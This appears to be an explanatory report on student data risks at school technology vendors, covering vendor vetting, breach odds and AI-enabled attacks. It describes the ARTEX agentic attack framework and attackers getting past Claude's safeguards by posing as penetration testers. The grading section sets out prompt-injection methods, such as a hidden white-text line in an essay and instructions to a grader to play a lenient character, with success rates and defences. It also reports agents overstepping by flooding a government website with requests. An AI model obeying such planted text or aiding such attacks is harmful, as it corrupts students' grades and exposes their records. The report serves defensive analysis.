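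Most districts don't have enough staff to vet vendors thoroughly. In CoSN's 2026 survey, 65 percent said they were understaffed for cybersecurity. Among districts with fewer than 1,750 students, 78 percent had between one and three IT staff, who also have to fix laptops and keep the network running. A small district may use fewer products, but the audit report for each is just as long as it would be for a large district. In an earlier CoSN survey on privacy, described in THE Journal's *For Ed Tech Leaders, Student Data Privacy Is Critical* (2025), 60 percent named time as a barrier to improvement and 60 percent named manpower. Fewer named a lack of privacy expertise (38 percent) or money (36 percent).

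Sharing the work could save districts many hours. Suppose a common contract and a state's security review cut the work to one hour each for 200 of the 300 vendors. The district could then spend 40 hours on each of the ten vendors with the most sensitive records and six on each of the remaining 90. The total would be 200 + 400 + 540 = 1,140 hours, a saving of more than a third, and companies like PowerSchool would get far closer attention. They should get more time because the company that runs the SIS can do much more harm than a quiz maker that has only Josie's first name.

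### Free tools

A teacher can start using a free tool in a minute by accepting its standard terms. There is no purchase order to alert the district, and often no company representative willing to negotiate. CoSN found that 86 percent of districts now have some process for vetting free tools, but progress seems to have stalled since its 2025 survey:

| Practice for free tools | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
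|---|---|---|---|
| IT must review the tool | 60% | 69% | 65% |
| The district has a list of approved apps | 42% | 59% | 61% |
| There is a set process for adding to the list | 40% | 56% | 56% |
| A named person can approve a tool | 30% | 39% | 34% |
| No process | 20% | 12% | 14% |

The changes since 2025 are small enough to be chance, because that year's survey had a margin of error of four percentage points. The answers also come from technology leaders, who know the rule but may not know how often teachers follow it. One respondent to the 2026 survey said this of their own district. If teachers often don't follow the rule, that would fit the survey by Kelso and colleagues, in which few educators considered security or privacy when choosing an app.

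A district can help enforce its rule by blocking unapproved sites on school devices, and it can usually stop students from signing in to unapproved apps with their school Google or Microsoft accounts. Neither measure stops a teacher from typing a class list into an app at home. Deciding requests quickly would probably help as much as adding another block, since a teacher who has to wait months for an answer has a strong reason not to ask.

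Some free products are safe enough without a contract because students can use them without creating an account or giving their names. If a tool needs names, the district can ask the company to sign the standard agreement, and a company that hopes to sell a paid version later may well agree.

### Vendors that are sold or fail

Vetting assesses a company at one moment, but small education companies are sold or run out of money fairly often. The best-known failure is AllHere, a start-up that built a chatbot called Ed for the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the US. Ed used students' grades, attendance and test results to give families advice. The district launched it in March 2024 under a contract worth up to $6 million. By mid-June, AllHere had put most of its staff on unpaid leave and its chief executive had left. The district, which had paid about $3 million, took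 the chatbot offline, and AllHere filed for bankruptcy in August.

In early July, before the bankruptcy filing, The 74, an education news site, published a former AllHere engineer's claim that the chatbot broke the district's privacy rules. He said it put students' personal details into prompts that didn't need them, shared those prompts with other companies and processed many of them on servers abroad. This is one former employee's account, but if he was right, a contract and a review by a very large district had failed to prevent basic misuse of the data. Federal prosecutors later charged the company's founder with defrauding investors by exaggerating its revenue and customers. A district that relied on the company's list of satisfied customers might also have been deceived.

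A district learns little from a privacy questionnaire about whether a vendor will soon run out of money. For a product that will hold sensitive data, the district could ask how many months of funding the company has and who would delete the records if it closed. The district should also keep a current copy of anything it can't do without. Once the vendor's staff have left, there may be nobody to answer a deletion request, and a bankruptcy court may treat the customer database as an asset to sell. When the college-planning company ConnectEDU went bankrupt in 2014, the FTC warned the court that selling students' data could break the company's promises to them.

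A sale to a healthy company can also weaken a vendor's promises. Under the consortium's 2020 agreement, a vendor must tell the district within 60 days after a sale closes and provide the new owner's written assurance that it will honour the terms. The district can leave if it objects to the buyer. By the time the district learns of the sale, though, the buyer may have had the data for two months, and switching products in the middle of a school year is hard.

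### AI features that arrive after approval

A vendor can also change the product after the district approves it. Suppose Josie's district approved the reading app in 2024, and two years later the company adds an AI tutor that comments on her answers. The tutor works by sending her text, and perhaps the recordings of her voice, to an AI company the district has never heard of. The app still collects the same fields, so the contract's schedule of data may look correct. The 2020 agreement requires the vendor to bind its subcontractors to equivalent terms, but it doesn't require the district's consent to each new one. The latest SOC 2 report may cover a period before the feature existed.

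If the district reviews the app only at contract renewal, it could take a year or more to notice a new AI feature. The contract can prevent most of this delay by requiring the vendor to give notice before such a feature goes live, name the companies that will receive data, and keep the feature off until an administrator turns it on. The last requirement matters most because a notice can easily sit unread in a shared inbox through August. PowerSchool's remote support setting showed how long a route to student data can stay open when nobody in the district knows about it.

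Few districts appear to have adjusted their purchasing rules to AI. In CoSN's 2026 survey, 79 percent had some guidelines on generative AI, but only 34 percent had updated their data privacy policies for it, and 19 percent had updated their rules for adopting technology. Alberta's new privacy law, by contrast, requires a public body to assess the privacy risks of a substantial change to an existing service if a leak could cause significant harm. The body must also send the assessment to the privacy commissioner if the service handles highly sensitive data. The rules class all personal information about minors as highly sensitive, so adding an AI tutor to an approved app could well require a new assessment, but the school board would have to know about the change to carry one out.

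## How AI changes the work of attackers

With AI, breaking into computer systems takes less effort. This matters most for small vendors, which used to be hardly worth a skilled criminal's time. There is good evidence that attackers now use AI agents against banks, technology companies and governments, but very little from education. The College Board, the nonprofit that runs the SAT, appears to be the only school vendor that has publicly linked one of its own breaches to AI tools, and on 2 December 2026 it still called that assessment preliminary.

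### When a small vendor becomes worth attacking

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack a company when:

chance of success × gain > cost

An attacker has to weigh the likely payout against the price of tools, the time the attack takes and the risk of prison. Suppose a criminal thinks the five-person company behind Josie Pruitt's reading app might pay $20,000 to keep its records private, and puts the chance of getting in and collecting the money at 5 percent. The attack is then worth 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000 on average. If it takes a week of skilled work worth $3,000, a sensible criminal will choose another target. If AI agents can do most of that work for $100, the attack becomes profitable, even though the company's wealth and security haven't changed.

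The smallest gain worth pursuing is the cost of an attack divided by its chance of success. In this example, which uses made-up figures, it falls from $60,000 to $2,000, an amount far more companies could pay. AI may also raise the chance of success by trying more ways in, which would lower the minimum further.

Even when breaking in takes less work, someone still has to figure out what the stolen data is worth, make the demand, negotiate and launder the money. The gain could also shrink if many criminals are selling similar records. A vendor with five employees may be unable to pay anything, although the thief could demand money from its customers instead, as happened to school boards that used PowerSchool.

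The argument also applies only where cost deterred attackers. Matthew Lane got into PowerSchool with a stolen password, copied the records with a script and demanded about $2.85 million. AI could have saved him some effort, but the attack already cost very little compared with the sum he wanted. Large vendors were already worth attacking, so falling costs should increase the likelihood of an attack more for small ones.

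### The odds for a district with 300 vendors

A small risk at each vendor adds up to a large one for a district that uses hundreds. Suppose a district has 300 vendors, each with an independent 0.2 percent chance of a breach in a given year. The chance that none of them is breached that year is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 percent, which leaves about a 45 percent chance of at least one breach. In general, for *n* vendors with a yearly chance *p* each, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

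| Yearly chance at each vendor | Chance of at least one breach among 300 | Average number of breaches a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.3 |
| 0.2% | 45% | 0.6 |
| 0.4% | 70% | 1.2 |

If cheaper attacks doubled each vendor's annual risk of a breach from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, the district would have at least one breach in most years, up from slightly less than half of years. The average number of breaches would double, but the chance of at least one in a given year would rise by less because some years would have two or more. Halving the number of vendors to 150 would bring that chance back to about 45 percent.

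Nobody has measured the yearly chance that a product is breached, so 0.2 percent is only an illustration, but it isn't absurd. Across the 10,200 products in LearnPlatform's data, it would mean about 20 breached products a year. Fewer education companies than that seem to have made national news over a breach in 2026, but small companies seldom do, and many of the products hold no student data.

The assumption that breaches are independent is the weakest part of the calculation. Vendors rent servers from the same few cloud companies, build on the same free code and buy the same support or file transfer software. Frontline lost data in 2026 through a flaw in another company's product, and that company's other customers could have had the same problem.

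Suppose instead that the 300 vendors form 30 groups of ten. Each group shares one essential piece of software, and breaches come only from a flaw in that software, which again has a yearly chance of 0.2 percent. The chance of any breach in a year falls to about 6 percent, but each flaw exposes ten vendors, so the average is still 0.6 vendor breaches a year. Shared software therefore makes breaches rarer and larger. Real vendors face both kinds of risk, so a district might go several years without a breach and then have several vendors report one in the same week.

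AI probably makes vendors' risks more correlated. An agent that finds a flaw in a popular product can quickly try to exploit it at every company that runs the product. A new attack tool also raises the risk for all 300 vendors in the same month, even if their software differs.

### From writing malicious code to running the attack

Some of the best-documented early cases come from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, because it can see how criminals use them. Its threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies, and then threatened to publish it. The criminal also used Claude to help decide which data to take and how much to demand, which was sometimes more than $500,000. This was the same kind of extortion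 as Lane's, and it suggests that AI can also reduce attackers' work after the break-in.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had disrupted a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm running defensive tests. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation by itself. People still made decisions at key points, and Claude's errors hindered the operation.

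These two cases were unusual when they happened. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most of the users wanted help preparing an attack. 69 percent used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5 percent used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

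The study also found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Anthropic based each account's risk score on the threat the user posed, how much the AI had helped and how much harm could follow. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may reflect better detection. The sample was also not random, because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse.

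One result weakens the case for the common practice of judging attackers by their range of techniques. The Chinese espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used no wider a range of techniques than dozens of accounts rated medium risk. It stood out because it had built software around Claude that let the model move from one stage of the attack to the next without human input. In 2025 a group had to build that software itself, but by the autumn of 2026 anybody could download something similar.

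Testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2026 described attackers moving from asking a model questions to giving agents tasks to carry out. In one recent case, a group with suspected links to China used agents against Asian technology companies. The agents stored what they found, mapped the target and chose their next tool themselves.

### What ARTEX does

ARTEX is an agentic attack framework, software that lets AI agents carry out several stages of a computer intrusion. Its developer, a Chinese security engineer who posts as Autumn-27, published it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for legitimate penetration testing. The user connects an AI model and describes a goal in ordinary words. ARTEX creates agents that specialise in different parts of the job, according to *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026).

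The FBI issued an alert on 13 November about ARTEX, a tool that automates cyberattacks. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that in some intrusions attackers gained privileged access, such as an administrator's rights, less than three hours after first targeting a victim. The FBI also warned that ARTEX lets people with little technical skill attack several targets at once.

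The three-hour figure describes "some intrusions", so it may be closer to the fastest case than the typical one. That speed would also have made little difference to the outcome for many school vendors. Whoever copied California's test files from ETS, for example, had almost four months to do it. Speed helps attackers more by letting them move on to the next victim sooner, which makes small vendors practical targets.

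A faster attack would give a vendor that watches its systems closely less time to react. But the FBI said ARTEX also generates a high volume of attempts that set off defenders' sensors. A vendor that reads its alerts and can cut off access at night or during a holiday may therefore be better protected than one that has bought more software. Illuminate left 44 alerts unread while the attacker copied the backups.

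The alert's description of likely targets fits school vendors well. According to the alert, ARTEX is good at finding systems that security staff watch less closely, such as partner and supplier portals, older services and links to other companies' software. Its agents can also map which organisations trust one another and attack a weak third party. PowerSchool's support portal was an old system of this kind, and a login there gave access to thousands of districts' databases. Lane did not need AI to use it, but an agent searching for such a portal might have found it sooner.

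Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed attackers had used ARTEX against ConnectWise, whose software many IT firms use to manage their clients' computers. A breach at such a supplier could reach a small district through its outside IT firm, even if every company that holds the district's student data is secure.

### Why taking the code down did not stop it

Greig reports that ARTEX's author posted a statement on 8 October denying any part in the attacks and later removed the code from GitHub. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, dates the removal to 8 October. Greig dates the tool's release to August, and ThreatRoundup dates it to July. By either account, the tool was public long enough for others to copy it. Cox spoke to several people who were still distributing it in late November, and the FBI warned of modified versions and a commercial one.

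Use of ARTEX seems to have grown after the removal. Of the 8,427 control panels found visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, 7,596, or 90 percent, first appeared after 8 October. The count includes some panels that belong to researchers and legitimate testers, and it may miss panels on private networks. The removal didn't prevent the growth, but it probably didn't cause it either, since the tool was only a few months old and the press was writing about it constantly.

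Removing every copy of ARTEX wouldn't solve the problem either, because Google's threat researchers have seen attackers use several similar frameworks. On 5 December, the FBI issued a second notice that covered agentic attack frameworks in general. It added law enforcement to the list of targets and said the campaigns had been running since at least October, but did not name any victims or say how many incidents there had been.

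People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to the December notice. This limits the danger to schools in one way, because an agent won't decide by itself to attack a reading app. But one person can choose many targets. The security firm CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a single group using ARTEX. A criminal could easily use the same tool against a published list of education companies.

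### Cheap models are often good enough

ARTEX works with almost any AI model, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The FBI examined attacker-controlled copies of the tool and found Chinese models most often, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. The FBI said this was because the models were capable enough, cost little, and showed no visible guardrails when the user described the job as penetration testing.

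Many of DeepSeek's models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. A company that runs a closed model can ban an account, as Anthropic did 832 times in its study, but the maker of an open-weight model can't switch off a copy on somebody else's server.

Open-weight models are usually weaker than the best closed ones. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If that holds, a skill that first appears in a closed model in June will be available to everyone by about the end of the year. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* reports that one closed model, Anthropic's Mythos, has already completed every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an agent can find and exploit flaws by itself. It was the first model to do so.

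Controls on the strongest closed models therefore give vendors some time, perhaps half a year, to fix their systems each time models reach a new level of skill. The controls may offer less protection against ordinary crime. The popularity of DeepSeek's cheap models suggests that many attackers don't need the best model, and a small school vendor is probably an easier target than a bank.

Some attackers don't pay for the AI they use. Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal other companies' keys to AI models, then using the stolen keys to run the search for more keys. For these groups, the $100 in the cost calculation above would be closer to zero.

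### The College Board breach

On Thanksgiving, 26 November 2026, students began receiving password-change emails they hadn't asked for. The next evening, College Board's *Security Incident Updates* (2026) confirmed that intruders had reached the system where students and professionals create accounts and the one that takes applications for the CSS Profile, a financial aid form that hundreds of private universities require.

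College Board told BleepingComputer that the attackers used AI tools to find a flaw in the sign-up page for professional accounts and got in through it, according to ThreatRoundup's *College Board Breach Hits Financial Aid Forms* (2026). College Board has not described the flaw publicly.

| Question | What College Board had said by 2 December |
|---|---|
| What did the intruders see? | Basic account information, such as names and email addresses, for a subset of users |
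| What could they do? | Start password resets for some accounts |
| Did they reach test scores or exam content? | "No evidence" of improper access |
| Did they take financial aid records? | Still under investigation at an outside vendor |
| How many accounts? | A small portion of users, with no number |

The fourth row matters most. A separate company that stores submitted financial aid information had its own breach at the same time, and College Board believes the two are linked. The CSS Profile and its document service collect Social Security numbers, household income, assets and tax returns. The known loss is mostly names and email addresses, but if somebody also copied those records, this would be among the most damaging breaches of a school vendor, because it would expose the parents' finances as well as the student's identity.

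It is also unclear whether the attackers got into students' accounts. Starting a password reset normally only sends an email to the account's owner, which is annoying but harmless. ThreatRoundup's summary says the attackers changed some passwords, and students reported changes that all came from North Bergen, New Jersey, though the attackers may only have rented a server there. College Board (2026) says it disabled the accounts where it detected this activity, but doesn't say whether anyone had got into them first.

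As with Canvas, both the attack and the response disrupted students. College Board stopped creating new accounts and took the CSS Profile offline. *College Board Hack Delays Early Applicants and Impacts SAT Takers* (Alonso, 2026) reports that the Profile was still down on 1 December, when many colleges' early-decision applications were due. Early-decision applicants promise to enrol if the college admits them, so a family that needs aid has good reason to want an aid offer on time. College Board asked colleges to be flexible but could not make them extend their deadlines.

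The SAT went ahead on 5 December as planned, but students first had to check that they could still sign in. College Board had signed users out, begun resetting their passwords and added a one-time code, sent by email or text, to every login. A code can keep out someone who has changed a student's password, unless they can also read the student's email. The codes would not have closed the flaw in the sign-up page, because that page was for people who didn't yet have an account.

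The genuine reset emails also gave fraudsters something to imitate. College Board told users that its messages would send them to its own website and never ask for an old password or a Social Security number. That helps a careful reader, but a student worried about being locked out the night before an exam may not stop to check.

### How firmly is ARTEX linked to it?

College Board said in a statement that its "preliminary assessment" is that the activity involved sophisticated AI tools that attackers had recently used against other major institutions. The statement doesn't mention ARTEX, but a spokesperson told ABC News that the incident showed signs of "ARTEX or some other agentic AI attack framework" (*College Board investigating possible AI cyberattack that exposed user data*, 2026).

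The claim became firmer as other outlets repeated it. *College Board says ‘sophisticated AI tools’ used to breach user accounts* (Greig, 2026) quotes a version given to NPR that ends at the word ARTEX. NPR's own story, *College Board says hackers likely used AI to access student accounts* (Marx, 2026), describes the use of AI as likely in its headline. By 2 December, the summary of Alonso's article said College Board had attributed the hack to ARTEX. *College Board limits services as it investigates security incident* (Otto, 2026) is closer to what is known, reporting that the incident may have involved ARTEX or another such tool and that the FBI had not publicly confirmed a link.

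College Board hasn't explained what led it to suspect AI. The FBI tells companies to look for signs such as bursts of automated requests, accounts created seconds apart and the name "artex" in logs. The first two would fit an attack on a sign-up page, but a simple script can also produce them. The name "artex" would be better evidence of AI, although an attacker could put it there to mislead investigators.

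College Board also published the assessment quickly, on the evening after the first reports of suspicious emails, and its wording was no firmer five days later. ARTEX was an obvious suspect at the time. Earlier in November, an FBI official had told ABC News that the tool appeared unrelated to a string of recent problems, including outages at JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft Outlook (*Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions*, 2026).

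A breached organisation also has a reason to emphasise the attacker's sophistication, because an attack using advanced AI sounds less embarrassing than a flaw on its own sign-up page. College Board may still be right, but even proof that the attackers used ARTEX wouldn't show that they needed it. A patient person with ordinary tools might have found the same flaw, and fixing it beforehand would have stopped the attack with or without AI.

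### Phishing with better spelling and more detail

AI can also help an attacker steal an ordinary login. Poor grammar or a generic greeting used to give phishing messages away. A language model can now write a fluent message to each member of a district's staff for very little money, using names and events from the school's website. If the attacker already has stolen school records, the message can mention a real child.

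The figures on how much phishing uses AI are unreliable. Cyble's *AI Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI-written share of reported attacks jumped from 4 to 56 percent in December 2025. Cyble sells security services, and such a large rise in a single month could easily come from a change in detection or labelling. It is often impossible to tell from a message whether a person or a model wrote it.

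The FBI's complaints data is more reliable but less relevant to schools. The bureau received over 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for about 70 percent of the losses. The FBI said the total could be too low because victims may not realise AI was involved.

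In Anthropic's study, however, the use of Claude for phishing fell by 8.6 percent between the two halves of the year. The criminals may have switched to other models, or needed less help with a task that even weak models do well. In any case, phishing was already one of schools' most common problems, and a message from a colleague's stolen account can fool a careful reader without AI.

### Twice as many known flaws

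AI is also finding software flaws much faster. The security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025, and attributed most of the rise to AI. The technology site Clubic reported this in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

It also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. Attackers evidently aren't using most of what AI finds, but because the total number of flaws has doubled, the number exploited has roughly doubled too, from perhaps 700 to about 1,400. A vendor's staff have to fix the flaws in their own software, however small a share of the world total those are. The known number of exploited flaws is a minimum, because some victims never find out how an attacker got in.

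A flaw exists before anyone reports it, so a newly recorded flaw isn't necessarily a new danger. A vendor that uses the same AI as attackers can find a flaw before they do and fix it, but fixing takes longer than finding. When VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of flaws found with AI, it counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4 percent of these were marked as fixed, though some of the rest may have fixes that nobody has recorded yet.

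These counts probably understate the problem for small education companies. Public lists of flaws mostly cover products that many organisations install, such as operating systems and code libraries. They often omit flaws in a single company's own website, like the one on College Board's sign-up page. The five people behind Josie's reading app have to find such flaws themselves or pay somebody to look, while attackers can now use AI agents to search for them at almost no cost.

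### Has anyone linked another school vendor's breach to AI?

The College Board breach appears to be the only one at a school technology vendor so far in which attackers used AI. The thefts at PowerSchool, Illuminate and ETS relied on stolen logins and began before ARTEX's release. The attackers who breached Instructure and Frontline used software flaws. An AI model could have helped find those flaws, but neither company has publicly said that one did.

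Turnitin, whose software checks students' work for plagiarism, is a more recent case. Intruders had access to some of its systems from 1 October to 23 November and may have seen names and email addresses. *Letter from Turnitin CEO Chris Caren to customers on 30 November 2026* (Caren, 2026) says they exploited vulnerabilities and doesn't attribute the attack to AI. Turnitin had found no sign that they reached students' papers. *Cybersecurity incidents expose College Board, Turnitin user data* (Merod, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether the College Board and Turnitin incidents were related. They came to light in the same week, but Turnitin's had begun almost two months earlier.

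The FBI's November alert also left education off its list of ten targeted sectors. This is modest evidence that schools were not a main target, at least before the College Board breach. But the list includes technology and government, and the FBI may have counted a school software company under technology or a district under government. In guidance published in early December, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said it had responded to incidents at state and local organisations, but did not say whether any were schools.

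Other cases may have gone unnoticed, because investigators cannot easily tell when an attacker has used AI. An agent that logs in with a stolen password can leave much the same traces as a person or a script, and most vendors publish little about what their investigators found. Turnitin's customers may learn more, since the company has promised each affected institution a separate report by 14 December.

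## AI agents with legitimate access, and the risk to grades

An AI agent can get into a school system without breaking in if somebody with an account gives it access. Vendors build agents into their products, staff connect them to school accounts, and students and parents use web browsers that can click and type for them. An agent with this access can do harm if somebody tricks it or if it goes too far in trying to finish a task. No public report documents an agent changing a student's recorded grade without permission. But in tests of AI grading, a few lines added to a student's answer often raised the score.

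### Who lets the agent in

A district has the most control over agents that vendors build into a student information system (SIS) or learning management system (LMS), because an administrator can usually switch them off. Instructure announced one for Canvas in July 2025 as part of its IgniteAI features. Teachers can ask it in ordinary words to do tasks that would otherwise take many clicks. PowerSchool's assistant, PowerBuddy, mostly answers questions, and one version lets staff ask about their district's data. Vendors generally describe these tools as limited to what the signed-in user is already allowed to see and do. That is a real limit for a classroom teacher, but not much of one for a district administrator, who may be able to open every student's record.

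Staff can also connect an outside agent to a school account. In Canvas, unless the district has turned this off, a user can create an access token, and a program with that token can generally do whatever the user can. Josie Pruitt's teacher needs an agent to read one class's marks for one afternoon to help with progress reports, but a token with no expiry date could let it read and change the marks in all her classes a year later. A forgotten token poses a similar risk, on a smaller scale, to the old key that let an attacker into Illuminate. If she uses a personal AI account, the provider probably isn't a "school official" under federal privacy law.

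Browser agents are the hardest for a district to control. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, both launched in 2025, can work in web pages where the user has already signed in. MFA doesn't keep them out, because the user has already passed the check. When OpenAI launched Atlas, it said the agent could not run code in the browser, download files or install extensions, and would pause on certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Most of these limits protect the user's computer and money, and do little to restrict what the agent does on an ordinary page in a school portal. OpenAI also warned that instructions hidden in a web page could mislead the agent.

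| Who brings in the agent | What it can read | What it can change | Whose name is in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Usually whatever the signed-in user can | The tasks the vendor has built in | The user's, perhaps with a note that AI made the change |
| Member of staff | Whatever the token or permission covers, often all of that person's classes | Often marks, comments, due dates and messages | The staff member's, perhaps with the name of the connected program |
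| Student | Own marks and work, and classmates' names and posts | Own submissions, posts and messages | The student's |
| Parent | The child's marks, attendance and contact details | Messages and, in some districts, contact details | The parent's |

An account's permissions depend on the product and the district's settings. A parent's account can't normally change a grade, but in a district that lets parents update contact details online, an agent could mistakenly replace the phone number the school calls in an emergency.

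When something goes wrong with a grade, the gradebook history in Canvas shows who changed it, when, and what it was before. If an agent made the change with a teacher's token, the history shows the teacher's name. She may not know whether she made the change, the agent made it, or somebody else had her password. A separate account for each agent would settle this, but a teacher can't usually create one.

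### A hidden line in a history essay

Prompt injection is the placing of text in material an AI agent reads to make the agent follow instructions from someone other than its user. It works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is working on as one text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions it should follow.

Suppose a high school teacher asks an agent to mark 120 history essays in the LMS. One student has added an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white page, to give the essay full marks and raise the student's two previous grades.

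1. The agent extracts the text of the essay. This discards the colour, so the hidden line now looks like the rest.
2. The model receives the teacher's request, the marking criteria and the essay together.
3. The model may ignore the line, report it to the teacher or obey it.
4. If the model obeys, the result depends on what the teacher has allowed the agent to do.

| The agent's access | The essay's mark | The two previous grades |
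|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent suggests full marks, and the teacher may copy them into the gradebook | They stay the same |
| Read and write | Full marks go straight into the gradebook | They go up, under the teacher's name |
| Read and write, but the teacher confirms each change | The teacher sees full marks in a list of 120 and may well approve them | The teacher sees two changes she didn't ask for and will probably refuse them |

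Read-only access and confirmation both protect the previous grades fairly well, because the teacher either makes every change herself or sees one she wasn't expecting. They protect the new mark much less, because she was expecting a mark for this essay and a high one isn't suspicious in itself. If she spends ten seconds on each confirmation, she will confirm all 120 marks in 20 minutes without having read any of the essays. Confirmation would work better if the screen showed her the essay's text as the agent received it, with the hidden line visible.

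Read-only access also doesn't prevent theft. If the agent can send email or open web pages, a hidden instruction could make it send the whole class's marks to a stranger. A district that checks only what an agent can change will miss this risk.

### How often it works on AI graders

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest recent test. The researchers added one sentence to the end of 100 trial exam essays by ninth-grade students in Estonia. The sentence instructed the grader, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1, to award the maximum score. Every essay's score rose, by 2 to 16 points on a 27-point scale. The average gain was 6.43 points, nearly a quarter of the scale.

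This was a small side experiment with one model and an unprotected prompt, so it is close to a worst case. Karjus and colleagues thought a human checking the machine's work would probably catch such a sentence. That seems right if the sentence is in black text and the checker reads to the end, but less so if it is in white text in a pile of 120 submissions.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a much larger test. They took 30 questions in four subjects, with 100 genuine student answers to each, and had five AI models grade the answers with and without added text. The imagined attacker was an ordinary student who couldn't see the questions beforehand, the marking criteria or the grader's instructions, so the same text had to work on every question. They tried three methods:

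- a short instruction written by hand, for example telling the grader to ignore its criteria
- an instruction that a second AI model kept rewriting, using the scores as feedback
- a long run of invented examples in which weak answers received full marks.

On average, 56.9 percent of the attempts raised the score, counting any rise, however small. Results varied widely between models. The handwritten instructions worked every time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, while the first two methods succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The invented examples were the most effective method overall, and they worked on Claude too. But a student would find it hard to hide 32 fake answers with marks from anyone who opens the file.

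The researchers then tested two defences. One was a warning in the grader's instructions, and the other was a separate model, PIGuard, that screens each answer before grading. The table gives the share of attempts that still raised the score.

| Grading model | Handwritten instruction, with warning | Handwritten instruction, with screening | Invented examples, with warning | Invented examples, with screening |
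|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

The warning is free and barely affected honest students' marks, but it left a serious problem on most models. Handwritten instructions still raised GPT-5-mini's scores by an average of about a tenth of the maximum, which could be a whole letter grade. The warning's position seems to matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text by more than half, compared with about 30 percent for warnings placed after the answer.

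Screening did far better, but the comparison slightly overstates its advantage. Li and colleagues assumed that every answer the screen caught would then receive its proper score, and in a school somebody would have to do that rescoring. The published accuracy figures also imply that the screen wrongly flagged roughly 0.4 percent of normal answers. If 5 students in 1,000 tried a handwritten injection, the screen would flag about 5 of them and about 4 honest students, so nearly half of the flags would be wrong. A teacher should therefore read a flagged essay before taking any other action.

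Students have more places to hide text in computer code, since programmers routinely leave comments that the computer ignores. In *How to Trick Your AI TA*, Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025) adapted more than 20 methods to about 25,000 incorrect programs and counted a success only when the grade exceeded what the program deserved by more than 15 percent. The best method, telling the grader to play a lenient character, worked about 88 percent of the time across six models and 97.5 percent of the time on GPT-4.1 mini.

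The 97.5 percent success rate came from the most effective method on the most susceptible model, so it doesn't represent the typical risk. The average success rate across all methods ranged from 24 percent on Gemma 3 to 66 percent on Llama 3.1. When the added text made false factual claims, such as that the program had passed all its tests, Llama 3.2 tended to give lower marks. All six models were small or fairly old by the end of 2026.

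### Evidence that newer agents resist better

Evidence from outside education is encouraging. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people emailed an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules against obeying instructions in emails. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded. That would suggest a success rate below about 1 in 2,000 if the attempts were independent, but they probably weren't, because many people will have tried similar tricks. A determined attacker may also do better than volunteers.

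Grades may be harder to protect than secrets. The assistant had a rule never to reveal certain things, so it could treat any email that asked for them as an attack. A grading agent can't ignore what a student writes, because the mark has to depend on it. Many cases fall between an essay that argues well for its own importance and one that orders the grader to be generous. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly resisted direct orders, but gave way more often to examples that shifted its standard for a good answer.

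None of these studies let an agent write to a real gradebook. The grading experiments measured scores that a model produced when someone sent it an answer, and the email challenge tested the release of a secret. It is unknown how often a hidden line would make a current agent change an old grade. An agent may well do this less often than it inflates a mark, because changing old grades is further from the job the teacher asked for.

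### Agents that go too far on their own

An agent can also overstep when nobody has tried to trick it. On 17 June 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that publishes statistics on civil rights in schools, according to *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Transluce's researchers found the requests in the records of a Portuguese web archive, because the agents had used the archive's page-saving feature to fetch the data.

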